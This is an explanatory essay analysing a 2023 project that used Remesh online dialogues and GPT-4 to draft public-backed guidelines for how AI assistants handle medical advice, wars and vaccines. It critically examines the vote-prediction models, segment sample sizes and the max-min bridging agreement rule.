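# Drafting AI behavior guidelines with Remesh collective dialogues and GPT-4

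## What the project was and where its method came from

In 2023 four researchers asked about 4,700 people in the United States how AI assistants such as ChatGPT should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Participants typed answers in their own words on Remesh, a commercial platform for large online discussions, and voted on one another's answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, turned the answers that every demographic group tended to accept into draft rules. Experts and other members of the public criticized the drafts, the team revised them, and about 1,000 people per subject voted on the result. Overall support ranged from 75 to 81 percent. OpenAI paid for the work through a grant program. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* as a proof of concept, open to criticism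 at every step.

### Who decides what an assistant says

Anyone who builds an AI assistant has to decide how it responds when people disagree about the right response. A user may ask whether a vaccine is safe for her child, or which side started a war. The assistant can answer at length, answer with a warning, list competing views or refuse, and it will do much the same for a very large number of users. The law limits these options but leaves many open. The company steers the assistant's choice through training and written instructions, so it sets a rule even if it never writes one down.

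In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced its grant program, OpenAI argued that no single individual, company or country should dictate the answers to questions about how AI should behave. Its examples included when an assistant should criticize a public figure, how it should present disputed views, and whether its default persona should resemble the median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group.

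Letting the public decide how AI should behave raises two difficulties. People want conflicting things, so someone must decide which of their views end up in the rules. And good rules on medicine or war require knowledge that most people lack. Konya and colleagues therefore treated rule-writing as improving a text on two scales. Public input raises representativeness, which is how well the text reflects what an informed public agrees on. Expert input raises quality, which is how clear and unambiguous the text is and how well it reflects expert knowledge. The team admitted that two scales oversimplify what people want from a policy, but used them to structure the process, alternating public and expert input.

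### The grant program and the team

OpenAI's nonprofit arm opened the program on 25 May 2023 with ten grants of $100,000 each. It wanted experiments in what it called a democratic process, in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision by transparent means. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023, and release its code under an open-source license. The results would not bind OpenAI, at least for the time being, and the company said it cared more about progress on the process than about the answers. It limited the program to questions about model behavior because it could test a modified model against an unmodified one.

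OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 applications came from 113 countries, and that a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance picked the ten winners. The team's first topic closely matches a question on OpenAI's list, which asked when, if ever, assistants should give medical, financial or legal advice. Wars and vaccines were not on the list, though applicants could add questions. The vaccine topic served as a stress test. OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023) records that at a demo day in September 2023, the team said it could not tell whether the broad support it had found so far came from the method or from an issue that did not divide the parties much. It promised to try the most contentious topics next.

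Three of the four authors came to AI from peacebuilding and opinion research. Andrew Konya, the lead author, was co-founder and chief scientist of Remesh and a consultant to the United Nations. Lisa Schirch was a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame. Colin Irwin was a research fellow at the University of Liverpool and the UN liaison for an international association of opinion researchers. These three designed and tested the process, and Konya built the AI tools. The fourth author, Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, advised on the design.

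Two members of the team had overlapping interests in the project. Konya was testing Remesh, his own company's product. Ovadya was also advising the grant program, and the method rests partly on his earlier writing about how groups can answer questions collectively and how to rank answers by their appeal across divides. The team disclosed Konya's affiliation and put its code and data online, so outsiders can check the counts. But the experiments did not compare Remesh with a rival such as Polis, an open-source platform with a similar purpose, so they offer no evidence that Remesh does this job better than other tools.

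### What came from peace mediation

Mediators between hostile parties usually start by looking for points that both sides can accept. This common ground makes possible the harder bargaining needed for a final agreement, in which the two sides trade concessions. Konya and colleagues adopted the search for common ground but left out the bargaining, so their process has no direct way to settle questions without consensus.

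The project also took over an existing tool, Remesh. On 8 and 9 June 2020 the office of the UN special envoy for Yemen held an online consultation on a platform that Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, identify as Remesh. Over 500 Yemenis spent three hours discussing a ceasefire, the peace talks and humanitarian relief. The office's own account, *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, describes this as the first use of the technology in an active UN mediation. Two participants whom the office interviewed afterwards valued the anonymity, which let people talk freely. One of them, Muna Luqman, the founder of an aid organization, also said the session moved too quickly for her to answer most of the open questions. The other, the journalist Ahmed Baider, had to keep refreshing the page over a slow connection.

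The next sessions were in Libya, where about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 joined a two-hour session on 16 October 2020, two days before the youth track of the peace talks began, according to the UN mission there, UNSMIL. In January 2021 the acting head of the mission, Stephanie Williams, put questions to another 1,000 people. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76 percent favored national elections that December and 69 percent wanted a unified interim executive beforehand. According to Wählisch and Kufus, Williams took findings from such sessions to the negotiating parties and the UN Security Council, and the mission published them as a possible way to put pressure on the talks. The January percentages describe the whole group, whereas the 2023 project would build its method on agreement within each part of a divided population.

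Konya and colleagues also cite a live session that the UN's envoy to Iraq, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, held with voters in September 2021, four weeks before a national election. UN Iraq (2021) describes the session but doesn't name the software. The UN's political affairs department, in an entry published by the research center IRCAI (2021), listed Iraq among the places where it was following up its dialogues in Libya and Yemen.

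The precedents show that such sessions can reach a thousand people in a country at war. They are weaker evidence that the sessions changed what negotiators did, and much of the record comes from the people who ran them. Wählisch worked on these dialogues at the UN and had written about the Libyan ones with Konya and Irwin. He and Kufus nonetheless argue that peace dialogues often exist more to build trust between people than to reach a conclusion, and that no software can speed up building trust. This counts against an easy transfer of the method. Participants on Remesh never get to know one another, which Konya and colleagues list as a limitation but defend as a deliberate choice that reduces bias.

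### What came from citizens' assemblies

People who do not share the same facts struggle to find common ground, so the team looked to the citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary residents, usually chosen by lot. Unlike poll respondents, assembly members hear balanced evidence on a public question and discuss it before they recommend anything.

Konya and colleagues estimate that an assembly takes months to prepare and costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, while an online dialogue takes hours or days and costs a few thousand. They kept the steps of an assembly in order but shortened each one. Participants in the 2023 sessions received a short explanation of AI assistants and of the issue, the same for everyone regardless of what they already knew, and then read and judged one another's written answers. The team accepted that this works only for subjects people can grasp quickly.

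### The five steps of a run

Before each run, the organizers decide on the question and the population the answer should represent. The team chose the United States for all three runs. Konya and colleagues call the product a policy, though they note that it was closer to a set of plain-language guidelines. Each rule in the guidelines is a clause. The facilitators are the project team members who write the session materials, select clauses and edit the text.

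The public takes part through collective dialogues, online sessions where a moderator sends a group messages, polls and open questions. Participants answer each open question in writing and then vote on other people's answers, a step called a collective response process. Nobody can read hundreds of answers, so software predicts how each person would have voted on the rest. In a live dialogue, everyone takes part at once and the moderator can change course. In an asynchronous one, participants work through a prepared script whenever they like. This removes the time pressure that Luqman complained of, but the moderator can't follow up on an unexpected answer.

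The first step is to learn what the public thinks through a collective dialogue with 250 or 300 people. Participants answer questions about their demographics, get an explanation of the issue, and then answer questions that make them weigh trade-offs and read about other people's experience. At the end, the moderator asks what rules they would want, and those answers are the raw material for the guidelines.

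In the next stage, drafting, software computes agreement with the answers separately for each segment, meaning a demographic group such as Republicans or people aged 18 to 24. It ranks the answers by how acceptable they are across segments. GPT-4 summarizes the top answers, uses them to write clauses, typically 30 to 40, and estimates how well the participants' answers justify each clause. The facilitators then choose 7 to 15 clauses for the first draft.

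In the third step, the facilitators send the draft to experts, who point out gaps, vague wording and conflicts with knowledge in their field. The facilitators decide what to change, and the exchange can go through several rounds. The experts were doctors and medical researchers, UN personnel, specialists in AI policy, and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues about vaccines. The facilitators found them through personal networks and had no rule for choosing them, and different acquaintances might have suggested different edits.

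The fourth step returns the guidelines to the public, because experts may move the text away from what the public wanted. A second group of 250 or 300 people, usually in an asynchronous dialogue, reads the guidelines and says for each section whether they support it, what worries them and what would improve it. The facilitators then revise the guidelines again, for instance to address the concerns of people who didn't support them. They also ask for reasons to support or oppose the guidelines as a whole, and combine a varied selection of the most agreed-upon reasons into a citizens' statement. The idea for the statement comes from panels of citizens who deliberate on a ballot proposal and summarize the arguments for other voters. The team warned that its own version may not meet the same standard of deliberation.

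About 1,000 people take part in the final vote. They learn about the issue and how the guidelines were made, read the guidelines alongside the citizens' statement, and vote on each clause and then on the whole. The two measures of the outcome are overall support, the share of all participants in favor, and bridging support, the share in favor within the least supportive segment. Separately, GPT-4 compares every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and labels each pair consistent, neutral or conflicting.

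### Size, duration and cost

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research, and balanced each sample against census figures. Participants earned between $12 and $15 an hour, and around 90 percent of those who joined a dialogue completed it. Each run produced about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes.

| Topic | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Final vote | All recruits | Duration | Recruitment cost |
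|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,500 | about 2 weeks | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,600 | about 2 weeks | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,600 | about 2 weeks | $9,544 |

Konya and colleagues advertise a process that costs around $10,000, but the figures in their table of runs cover only participant recruitment, at $8 a person for medical advice and about $6 for the other two topics. The figures leave out the facilitators' two weeks of work on each run, the experts' time, the use of GPT-4 and any fee for Remesh. The Remesh fee can matter, since Wählisch and Kufus credit a partnership with the company for a significant cut in the UN's costs. Recruitment for all three runs came to $31,195, less than a third of the $100,000 grant.

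The cost comparison with a citizens' assembly is therefore not like for like, because an assembly's price normally includes staff, venues and expert witnesses. The process is very probably still much cheaper, since three facilitators for two weeks cost far less than an assembly that sits for months. The time saving is easier to believe. At the demo day, the team estimated that comparable work in a peacekeeping setting might take six months.

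## How people answer and vote in a Remesh session

The team used vote percentages to pick raw material for its guidelines, and software predicted most of those votes. Whether the first drafts reflected public opinion therefore depends on what participants did in a session and on how accurately the software predicted the other votes.

### One participant's session

Participants in the first vaccine dialogue begin by answering demographic questions. The moderator then tells them what to expect and encourages them to answer honestly. The teaching messages and the open questions follow.

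The questions about rules come last, so participants have already judged other people's answers to several questions before they propose a rule. One of these final questions was how the AI should respond when there is no medical consensus or the subject is widely debated.

Konya and colleagues call the views they collect this way informed. Whether they are depends on the teaching material and the questions, which the facilitators write, and a slanted introduction could affect every later answer. Remesh uses language models to suggest better wording for questions, and moderators can rehearse a session with simulated participants, but neither tool guarantees balance. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) lists biased questions among the main risks of such dialogues and recommends training moderators to avoid them. The paper, which Remesh staff and a UN official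 first presented at a workshop in 2019, describes the method's early design.

The team also looked for signs that the discussion changed minds. Before and after the first two dialogues of a run, it asked participants whether the public has useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose every time. Konya and colleagues treat this as basic evidence of deliberation, but the poll measured confidence in the public, not opinions on vaccines or war. The study also had no comparison group that took the poll twice without the discussion in between.

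At the end of the first dialogues, 85 percent of participants called the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 78 percent believed the team would use their contributions appropriately, and 69 percent trusted the process to produce a policy that reflects informed public consensus. These figures leave out people who quit before the closing poll.

### Agreement votes and pair choice votes

After a participant answers an open question, Remesh shows them other participants' answers, without names, and asks them to vote in two ways. In an agreement vote, the participant sees one answer and says whether they agree with it. In a pair choice vote, they see two answers and pick the one they prefer.

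If a participant agrees with ten answers, pair choice votes can show which of them she prefers. But she has to choose one answer from each pair even if she dislikes both, so a pair choice vote alone can't show that she accepts either. Bilich and colleagues tried different mixtures of agreement votes and pair choice votes and found that about equal numbers of each gave close to the best predictions of agreement.

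According to Remesh's *How many votes were cast on an each response?*, the company expects each participant to complete 15 to 20 votes during a two-minute question in a live session. Participants can spend up to 80 percent of that time writing, and someone who used all of it would have 24 seconds left to vote. Someone who writes for a minute has three or four seconds per vote. Rounds in the 2023 live sessions lasted a few minutes, which allowed somewhat more time.

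Konya and colleagues intend the voting both to produce data and to help participants understand one another better by exposing them to other views. A few seconds is enough to react to a one-sentence answer, but it seems much less likely to be enough to understand someone who disagrees with you about vaccines. The team didn't test whether voting improved understanding.

### What participants and the moderator see

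When a round of a live session ends, a participant sees what percentage of the group agrees with their answer before the next question arrives. They can also open a small selection of answers that represents the range of opinion, with the group's level of agreement beside each one.

The moderator sees preliminary results while people are still voting, then final results that list common topics, the agreement with every answer overall and in each segment, and a representative selection of answers. Software chooses this selection so that each participant should prefer at least one answer in it to most other answers. On the current platform, Remesh calls it Highlights and limits it to ten answers. An answer that a minority strongly prefers can be selected even if most people disagree with it, so the moderator sees disagreements as well as the most popular answers.

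A results table from the vaccine dialogue shows why a single percentage is not enough. It covers 273 people and lists eleven answers, each with 55 percent overall agreement. One participant wanted the AI to rely heavily on the CDC and the WHO, the American and UN health agencies. Another wanted it to avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. A third wrote that people shouldn't take a vaccine until proper human studies exist, which doesn't answer the question about AI.

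If 55 percent of the group agree with giving users the best sources on both sides and 55 percent agree with avoiding the topic, at least 10 percent must agree with both. This is possible because agreement votes don't make participants choose between answers. Agreement varied more by age for some answers than for others. Among participants under 34, 46 percent agreed that the AI should provide all available information and refer people to the CDC, compared with 63 percent of those aged 55 and over. Agreement with avoiding the topic was 55 percent and 57 percent in the same two groups. The team ranked answers by agreement in the least favorable segment, so such differences decided which answers went forward.

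### What an asynchronous session loses

When participants work through the script in their own time, the session is easier to organize and the final results contain the same measures. But participants no longer see how many people agree with them or which answers represent the group. They still see some opposing views when they vote on other people's answers. The session lacks what Konya and colleagues call a convergent feedback loop, in which people respond to the group's results as they come in.

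The moderator can change the script while data comes in, but only people who join after the change see the new version, so not everyone answers the same questions.

Timing also affects which answers get votes. In an asynchronous session, participants vote on answers from people who came before them, so a late answer has few people left to vote on it, and the last participant's answer has none unless the platform corrects for this. The software then has to estimate support for late answers from very little data.

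With live feedback, a person who sees that 80 percent of the group disagrees with her may change her answer to fit in. The team used both modes but did not run the same dialogue in each, so the experiments don't show which mode measures opinion more accurately.

### Why software has to predict most votes

The 273 people in the vaccine dialogue each wrote an answer to the question about medical consensus. If each person submitted only one answer, there would be about 74,500 (273 × 273) pairs of a person and an answer. At 10 to 20 votes per answer, participants would cast 2,730 to 5,460 votes. Those votes would cover about 4 to 7 percent of the pairs, and software has to predict the rest.

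These calculated figures fit the platform's numbers and the team's totals. Remesh expects each participant to cast 10 votes per question in asynchronous sessions, once it has collected enough data, and 15 to 20 in a two-minute live question. When there are as many answers as participants, each answer receives on average as many votes as each participant casts. A typical run has 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or about 20 votes per answer. The average is roughly 17 if the total includes the votes on clauses in the final session.

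The share of combinations with a direct yes or no is even smaller, at 2 to 4 percent if half the votes are pair choices.

Having everyone vote on every answer would take too long. At four seconds a vote, 272 answers to one question would take each participant 18 minutes, and a session has several questions. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) note in *The Structure of Bridging* that participants on other such platforms also vote on only a small subset of the comments, and that Polis, too, fills in the missing votes before it sorts people into groups.

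### How the prediction works

Elicitation inference starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each answer. Each cell holds a score for how much that person likes that answer. The votes give evidence about a few cells, and the software must find scores for all of them that make the observed votes likely.

Bilich and colleagues set out the mathematics for Remesh's early version. Write *m*(*i*, *j*) for the score that participant *i* gives answer *j*, and *b*(*i*) for a number that captures how readily participant *i* agrees with answers in general. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model then has two rules:

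- Participant *i* agrees with answer *j* with probability σ(*m*(*i*, *j*) + *b*(*i*)).
- Participant *i* prefers answer *j* to answer *k* with probability σ(*m*(*i*, *j*) − *m*(*i*, *k*)).

For example, if a participant has *b* = 0.2 and an answer has a score of 0.4, the sum is 0.6, and the model gives her a 65 percent chance of agreeing. If another answer has a score of −0.6, the difference between the two scores is 1.0, and she has a 73 percent chance of preferring the first. Her general readiness to agree (*b*) does not affect the comparison, so pair choices are informative even for someone who agrees with almost everything.

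The votes alone can't determine 74,500 separate scores, so the model needs an assumption that links people and answers. The usual one is that opinions follow a small number of shared patterns, called latent factors. In the vaccine dialogue, one factor might be trust in health authorities and another a wish to hear all sides. The software derives the factors from the votes, so nobody has to name them. It gives each person and each answer a number for each factor. To calculate a person's score for an answer, it multiplies their two numbers for each factor and adds the results.

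With two factors, the software has to estimate two numbers for each of the 273 people and 273 answers, or 1,092 in total, and several thousand votes can support that. With five factors it has to estimate 2,730 numbers, which is also the total number of votes if each person casts ten. With so few votes, the model has to be simple, so its predictions will often be wrong for participants whose views do not follow the main patterns.

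Bilich and colleagues limited the table's nuclear norm, which measures the combined strength of all its patterns, instead of fixing the number of factors in advance. The limit favors tables that a few patterns can explain. This is a standard technique for completing tables with missing entries, and film recommendation systems solve a similar problem.

The last step turns scores into a percentage, and the result depends on the method. Bilich and colleagues averaged the probabilities across participants. Remesh's *Percent Agree*, a help page for the current platform, describes a different method, in which the software counts everyone with a score above zero as agreeing, then divides by the number of people who answered the question. Suppose the model gives each of 30 people a 55 percent chance of agreeing. The average is 55 percent, but a count of scores above zero gives 100 percent. Real groups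 are more mixed, so the gap is smaller, but a count can still make weak predictions look like firm agreement.

### How often the predictions are right

Bilich and colleagues tested their model on 110 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers answered questions such as what they like to do in their free time and what the most important political issue will be in five years. Each question drew an average of 136 answers, 1,537 agreement votes and 1,453 pair choices in four minutes. The researchers withheld some agreement votes and checked whether the model could predict them.

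The model's accuracy rose with the number of votes per person and leveled off at around 15 votes, where it predicted 70 to 80 percent of the withheld votes correctly. That score is hard to judge without knowing how many of the votes were agreements. If 70 percent were, always guessing "agree" would be right 70 percent of the time.

With 15 votes per person, the model's reported uncertainty about the percentage of the whole group that agrees with an answer was ±1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). Each answer then has about six direct agreement votes, which alone would leave an uncertainty of about ±20 points by simple arithmetic. The model gets the rest of its precision from votes on other answers, by assuming that opinions follow a few patterns. The ±1.5 points is the model's own estimate, and the researchers could not compare its predicted percentages with the true ones because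 the workers never voted on every answer.

The design also had to be fast, because a moderator in a live session needs results within seconds. The researchers' slower method for estimating uncertainty took 6 to 31 minutes. A faster approximation took about 10 seconds and came within 0.2 points of the slower method at 15 votes per person, but with fewer than two votes per person it seemed to understate the uncertainty considerably.

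Bilich and colleagues recommended that all results from a machine learning model include an estimate of confidence. The results table from the 2023 vaccine dialogue gives only percentages. Remesh also doesn't show how many votes each answer received, so a moderator can't tell whether a result of 55 percent is based on many votes or only a few.

### What the STUMP model added

By 2023 Remesh had switched to a model that also uses the text of the answers. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUMP, which combines a latent factor model with a large language model. The 2023 project cites this paper and describes Remesh's main model in the same terms.

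A latent factor model learns about an answer only from the votes on it, so it has no basis for predicting votes on an answer that nobody has voted on. A language model can use the answer's wording. If most young participants rejected an answer that told the AI to rely on the CDC, they will probably also reject a new answer recommending government health sources. The STUMP team aimed to carry learning across groups of people, subjects and languages, so that votes from one session could improve predictions in another. This should help most with answers that have few votes, such as the late ones in an asynchronous session.

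The prediction for a participant may also rest partly on how people in other sessions voted on similar sentences. Two answers can also look alike but differ in a word that matters a great deal to voters, such as "should" instead of "may".

The researchers tested STUMP on elicitation primitives, their term for the basic building blocks of a voting scheme, and used the results to design two complete schemes. Their main claim concerns efficiency, which they define as the number of opinions the software estimates for each vote or other input it collects. The formula is *NK*/*n*, where *N* is the number of people, *K* is the number of views on which the software estimates their opinions, and *n* is the number of inputs.

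In both schemes, efficiency grew in proportion to *n* because the number of votes per person stayed constant while the group and the list of views grew. With 273 people, 273 answers and 10 votes each, the software estimates 27 opinions per vote. With 546 people, 546 answers and the same 10 votes each, it estimates 55. In another version of the abstract, Konya and colleagues write that efficiency "grows boundlessly."

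A larger group gives the software more evidence about the patterns that people share. But efficiency here measures how many opinions the software predicts, so a session can be highly efficient even when its predictions for a particular group are poor. In the 2019 test, an earlier model was right roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time. STUMP was built to improve on that approach, so this figure may not apply to it.

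### How few votes a small segment casts

The team needed agreement within each segment as well as across the whole group. The table below estimates how many votes each answer received from people in various segments. It assumes 273 participants with the same mix as the team's vaccine sample, and that each person sees a random selection of answers, as Remesh's *Hidden Insights* describes. All figures except the sample shares are calculated.

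| Segment | Share of sample | People among 273 | Votes per answer | Answers with no vote from the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 30% | 82 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3% to under 1% |
| Republicans | 28% | 76 | 2.8 to 5.6 | 4% to under 1% |
| Black participants | 15% | 41 | 1.5 to 3.0 | 20% to 4% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 11% | 30 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 31% to 10% |

The ranges cover 10 to 20 votes per answer. The results table from the vaccine dialogue grouped everyone under 34 together, but the final vote used narrower age bands. The last row therefore shows the effect a narrower band would have had in a first dialogue.

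The vote counts include pair choices. If those make up half the votes, Black participants cast about one direct agreement vote on each answer. One or two votes can only produce an agreement rate of 0, 50 or 100 percent, so any other figure, such as 46 percent, comes from the model.

STUMP is efficient because each person's workload stays constant, but this means recruiting more people wouldn't give each answer more votes from small segments. If everyone still writes an answer and casts ten votes, doubling the number of participants would mean twice as many Black participants voting on twice as many answers, so each answer would still get about 1.5 votes from them.

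The team could have had everyone vote on the twenty highest-ranked answers to a question, which is about as many votes as a two-minute live question already requires. Each of those answers would then have received roughly 40 direct votes from Black participants. The team could also have shown each answer to more people from small segments. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, how to estimate a group's views with limited questions and missing answers.

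Another option is a measure that needs less data. Blair and colleagues prove that, for their measures of cross-group appeal, the number of participants needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comments, even when each person votes on few of them. Their guarantee does not cover Remesh's rule, which takes a comment's lowest agreement across segments fixed in advance and so needs a good estimate for each segment.

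### Whether predicted votes should count

The objection to this method is that it treats predictions as votes. When the software records that a participant agrees with an answer she never saw, it attributes to her an opinion she may never have formed, and she cannot see or correct it. The model also assumes that people who voted alike will keep voting alike, which is least reliable for anyone who disagrees with their group on one issue. Konya and colleagues want participants to change their minds after reading other views, and a model that extrapolates from past voting patterns may miss those changes.

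Predictions are still useful because without them, facilitators would have to rely on a handful of votes for each answer or choose among hundreds of answers by reading them, which would give them even more power than they already have. Pollsters also draw conclusions about people they never questioned, but they estimate the opinion of a population and don't assign a view to each person.

Konya and colleagues don't address the objection directly, but their process limits the role of predictions. The support figures include no predicted opinions because they come from the final session, where the list of clauses is short enough for everyone to vote on every clause.

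This protects the published figures better than the content of the guidelines. If the software wrongly predicts that a segment accepts an answer, and the answer becomes a clause, the final vote can expose the mistake. But an answer that it wrongly predicts a segment will reject drops down the ranking and may never become a clause, in which case no one votes on it in the final session. Participants in the second dialogue can raise the idea again if it occurs to them, and the facilitators then decide whether to add it.

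## Finding answers that every group accepts

After the software estimated how much of each segment agreed with each answer, Konya and colleagues ranked the answers by max-min bridging agreement, which is the level of agreement in the segment that agrees least. They treated the highest-ranked answers to each closing question as points of consensus. The ranking rule shaped the guidelines because it determined which answers GPT-4 worked from.

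### Why the least favorable segment decides

Write *a*(*j*) for the share of segment *j* that agrees with an answer, and *N* for the number of segments. The answer's score is

*b* = min(*a*(1), *a*(2), ..., *a*(*N*))

This *b* describes an answer and is unrelated to the prediction model's term for a participant's readiness to agree. An answer's score is the lowest agreement rate in any segment, whether the segment is defined by age, gender, religion, race or party. The segments overlap because every participant belongs to one in each category. If 80 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 45 percent of Republicans agree with an answer, and no other segment falls below 45 percent, the answer scores 45.

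The team compares its rule to the max-min principle of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society should judge inequalities by how they affect its least advantaged members. The team's version replaces individuals with demographic groups. It shares only the mathematical form of Rawls's principle, because Rawls was concerned with people's rights, income and opportunities, and a group isn't disadvantaged in that sense just because it dislikes a sentence about vaccines.

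The practical reason for the rule came from peace mediation, where a proposal is useless if one side rejects it. Suppose one group makes up 60 percent of a population and another makes up 40 percent. Ninety percent of the larger group and 15 percent of the smaller one accept answer A, or 60 percent overall. Answer B has 58 percent support in both groups. A wins on overall support, but B wins under the max-min rule because its lowest support in any group is 58 percent, compared with 15 percent for A. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* that a platform can't find answers with strong support in every part of the population if it treats its participants as a single mass. The max-min rule also gives a group no extra influence for having more participants.

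Some independent evidence suggests that this works better than counting approvals. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several rules on public Remesh data from dialogues in which samples of about 300 Americans discussed the right to protest. They used each rule to pick a short list of answers, then counted the participants who approved of none of them. On the two most divisive questions, the answers with the most approvals did about as well as a random list, or worse, because they tended to resemble one another and please the same people. Ranking answers by their level of agreement in the political group that agreed least did consistently better than counting approvals. The study defined groups only by political leaning, while the 2023 team used several dimensions at once.

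Polis uses a different formula for a similar purpose. It sorts participants into groups by how they vote, and with two groups it multiplies the two levels of agreement. An answer with 80 percent agreement in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.32, so it beats an answer with 55 percent in both, which scores 0.30. The max-min rule prefers the second answer. Grouping people by their votes also finds where opinions actually divide, which demographic groups may miss if, for example, opinions on vaccines depend more on trust in doctors than on age or gender. Konya and colleagues mention voting groups as an alternative. An advantage of demographic groups is that readers know who is in them.

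Under both formulas, an answer with 51 percent agreement in every segment bridges all the divides between segments, even though nearly half of each segment doesn't agree with it. Calling such an answer a "consensus" hides that disagreement. The 2023 process took the highest-scoring answers, and its description includes no minimum score.

### Eleven answers about vaccines

Eleven answers in the vaccine results table are at 55 percent overall, so a majority count can't separate them, but the rule can. The table below gives the lowest and highest segment percentages for six of them.

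| Answer, shortened | Lowest segment | Highest segment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer them to the CDC | 46% (under 34) | 63% (55 and over) | 17 |
| Give only information from the AMA, the American doctors' association | 46% (under 34) | 62% (55 and over) | 16 |
| Rely heavily on the CDC and the WHO | 49% (not religious) | 61% (religious) | 12 |
| State only well-known facts from both sides | 51% (under 34) | 63% (55 and over) | 12 |
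| Steer clear of the topic | 51% (women) | 59% (men) | 8 |
| Nobody should take the vaccine until human studies are done | 51% (55 and over) | 57% (four segments) | 6 |

The max-min rule scores two answers, avoiding the topic and opposing the vaccine, five points above referring people to the CDC, because agreement with them is more even across groups. But the five-point difference isn't reliable. Even if all 82 participants under 34 had voted on an answer themselves, chance in who joined the session would leave a standard deviation of about 5.5 points.

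The screenshot shows only the columns for age, religion and gender. The others, including political party, are cut off. The missing columns could only lower an answer's score, so the answer about steering clear could have scored at most 51 percent. There is also no evidence that any of these answers reached the drafting stage. Elsewhere the team cites a vaccine answer with a bridging agreement of 60 percent as the evidence for a clause. If that score was typical of the selected answers, all eleven answers here would have ranked too low to be selected.

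The overall scores are identical, which is unsurprising because the rows look like part of a list sorted by overall agreement. But it is odd that such incompatible answers also have similar scores within individual segments. All 77 segment figures in the table lie between 46 and 63 percent.

One possible reason is that some people agree with whatever they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. If 30 percent of participants agreed with everything, an answer with 55 percent support overall would have the support of only 36 percent of everyone else. In the protest data, Hafid and colleagues found that on four of the six questions, fewer than 5 percent of participants disagreed with all of five randomly chosen answers. This is compatible with acquiescence, but real consensus would produce the same result.

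Another possible reason is that the software has few direct votes from each segment and so pulls the segment's figure toward the group average. Suppose 75 percent of one segment and 35 percent of another, equally large segment agree with an answer. If the model halves each segment's distance from the average, it reports 65 and 45 percent. The answer's score, which is the lower figure, rises from 35 to 45, while an answer that 55 percent of both segments accept keeps its score. Such an error makes divisive answers look more acceptable than they are, although the rule is meant to mark them down.

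The published results don't show which explanation is right, or whether both are. They do suggest some real signal, because the segment with the lowest agreement is either the youngest or the non-religious participants for nine of the eleven answers. The two exceptions are the answers about steering clear and opposing the vaccine. The team could test for acquiescence by showing the same people two contradictory answers, and for the pull toward the average by comparing predicted figures with a full count of votes on a few answers.

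### A formula between the majority and the minimum

Konya and colleagues accept that their rule captures a narrow notion of consensus. It takes no account of how large a segment is, and the least agreeable segment determines the result alone. In an appendix they propose a general formula, which they did not use in the three runs. If *s*(*j*) is segment *j*'s share of the population, its weight is

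*w*(*j*) = e^(α(*b* − *a*(*j*))) × *s*(*j*)^β

and the answer's score *R* is the weighted average of agreement across the segments:

*R* = (*w*(1)*a*(1) + ... + *w*(*N*)*a*(*N*)) / (*w*(1) + ... + *w*(*N*))

The setting α controls how much extra weight goes to reluctant segments. At 0, reluctance makes no difference. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the least favorable segment. The setting β controls how much a segment's size matters. At 1, segments count in proportion to their population, and at 0 they all count equally. An intermediate value of one half gives small segments more than their proportional share.

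If three segments make up 30, 30 and 40 percent of the population, and 80, 60 and 50 percent of their members, respectively, agree with an answer, the lowest agreement is 0.5. With α = 5 and β = 0, the weights are e^−1.5 = 0.22, e^−0.5 = 0.61 and e^0 = 1. The weighted average agreement is 1.04 / 1.83, or 57 percent. The table compares this with other settings.

| α | β | What the score measures | Score |
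|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall agreement | 62% |
| 0 | 1/2 | Average weighted by the square root of segment size | 63% |
| 5 | 0 | Soft minimum | 57% |
| 5 | 1/2 | Soft minimum weighted by the square root of segment size | 56% |
| Very large | 0 | Strict minimum (max-min bridging agreement) | 50% |

The same answer can therefore score anywhere from 50 to 63 percent, depending on a judgment about fairness that cannot be derived from data. The team calls the choice of measure an open question and says the answer may depend on the situation. An organization that chose α and β after seeing the results could also choose which answers win, so it would need to set both in advance.

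### One wrong estimate can sink a good answer

The strict minimum uses only one of a dozen or so numbers, so if that number is wrong, the score is too. Suppose ten segments each have 60 percent agreement with an answer, but the software estimates 40 for one of them. The answer's score falls to 40, below that of an answer with 45 percent agreement in every segment. The soft minimum with α = 5 gives the first answer 55, so the mistake lowers its score much less. But if the 40 percent is correct, the soft minimum hides a real objection.

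Small segments are the most likely to cause this problem because they cast so few direct votes on each answer. Adding segments makes it worse because each one adds another estimate that could be too low.

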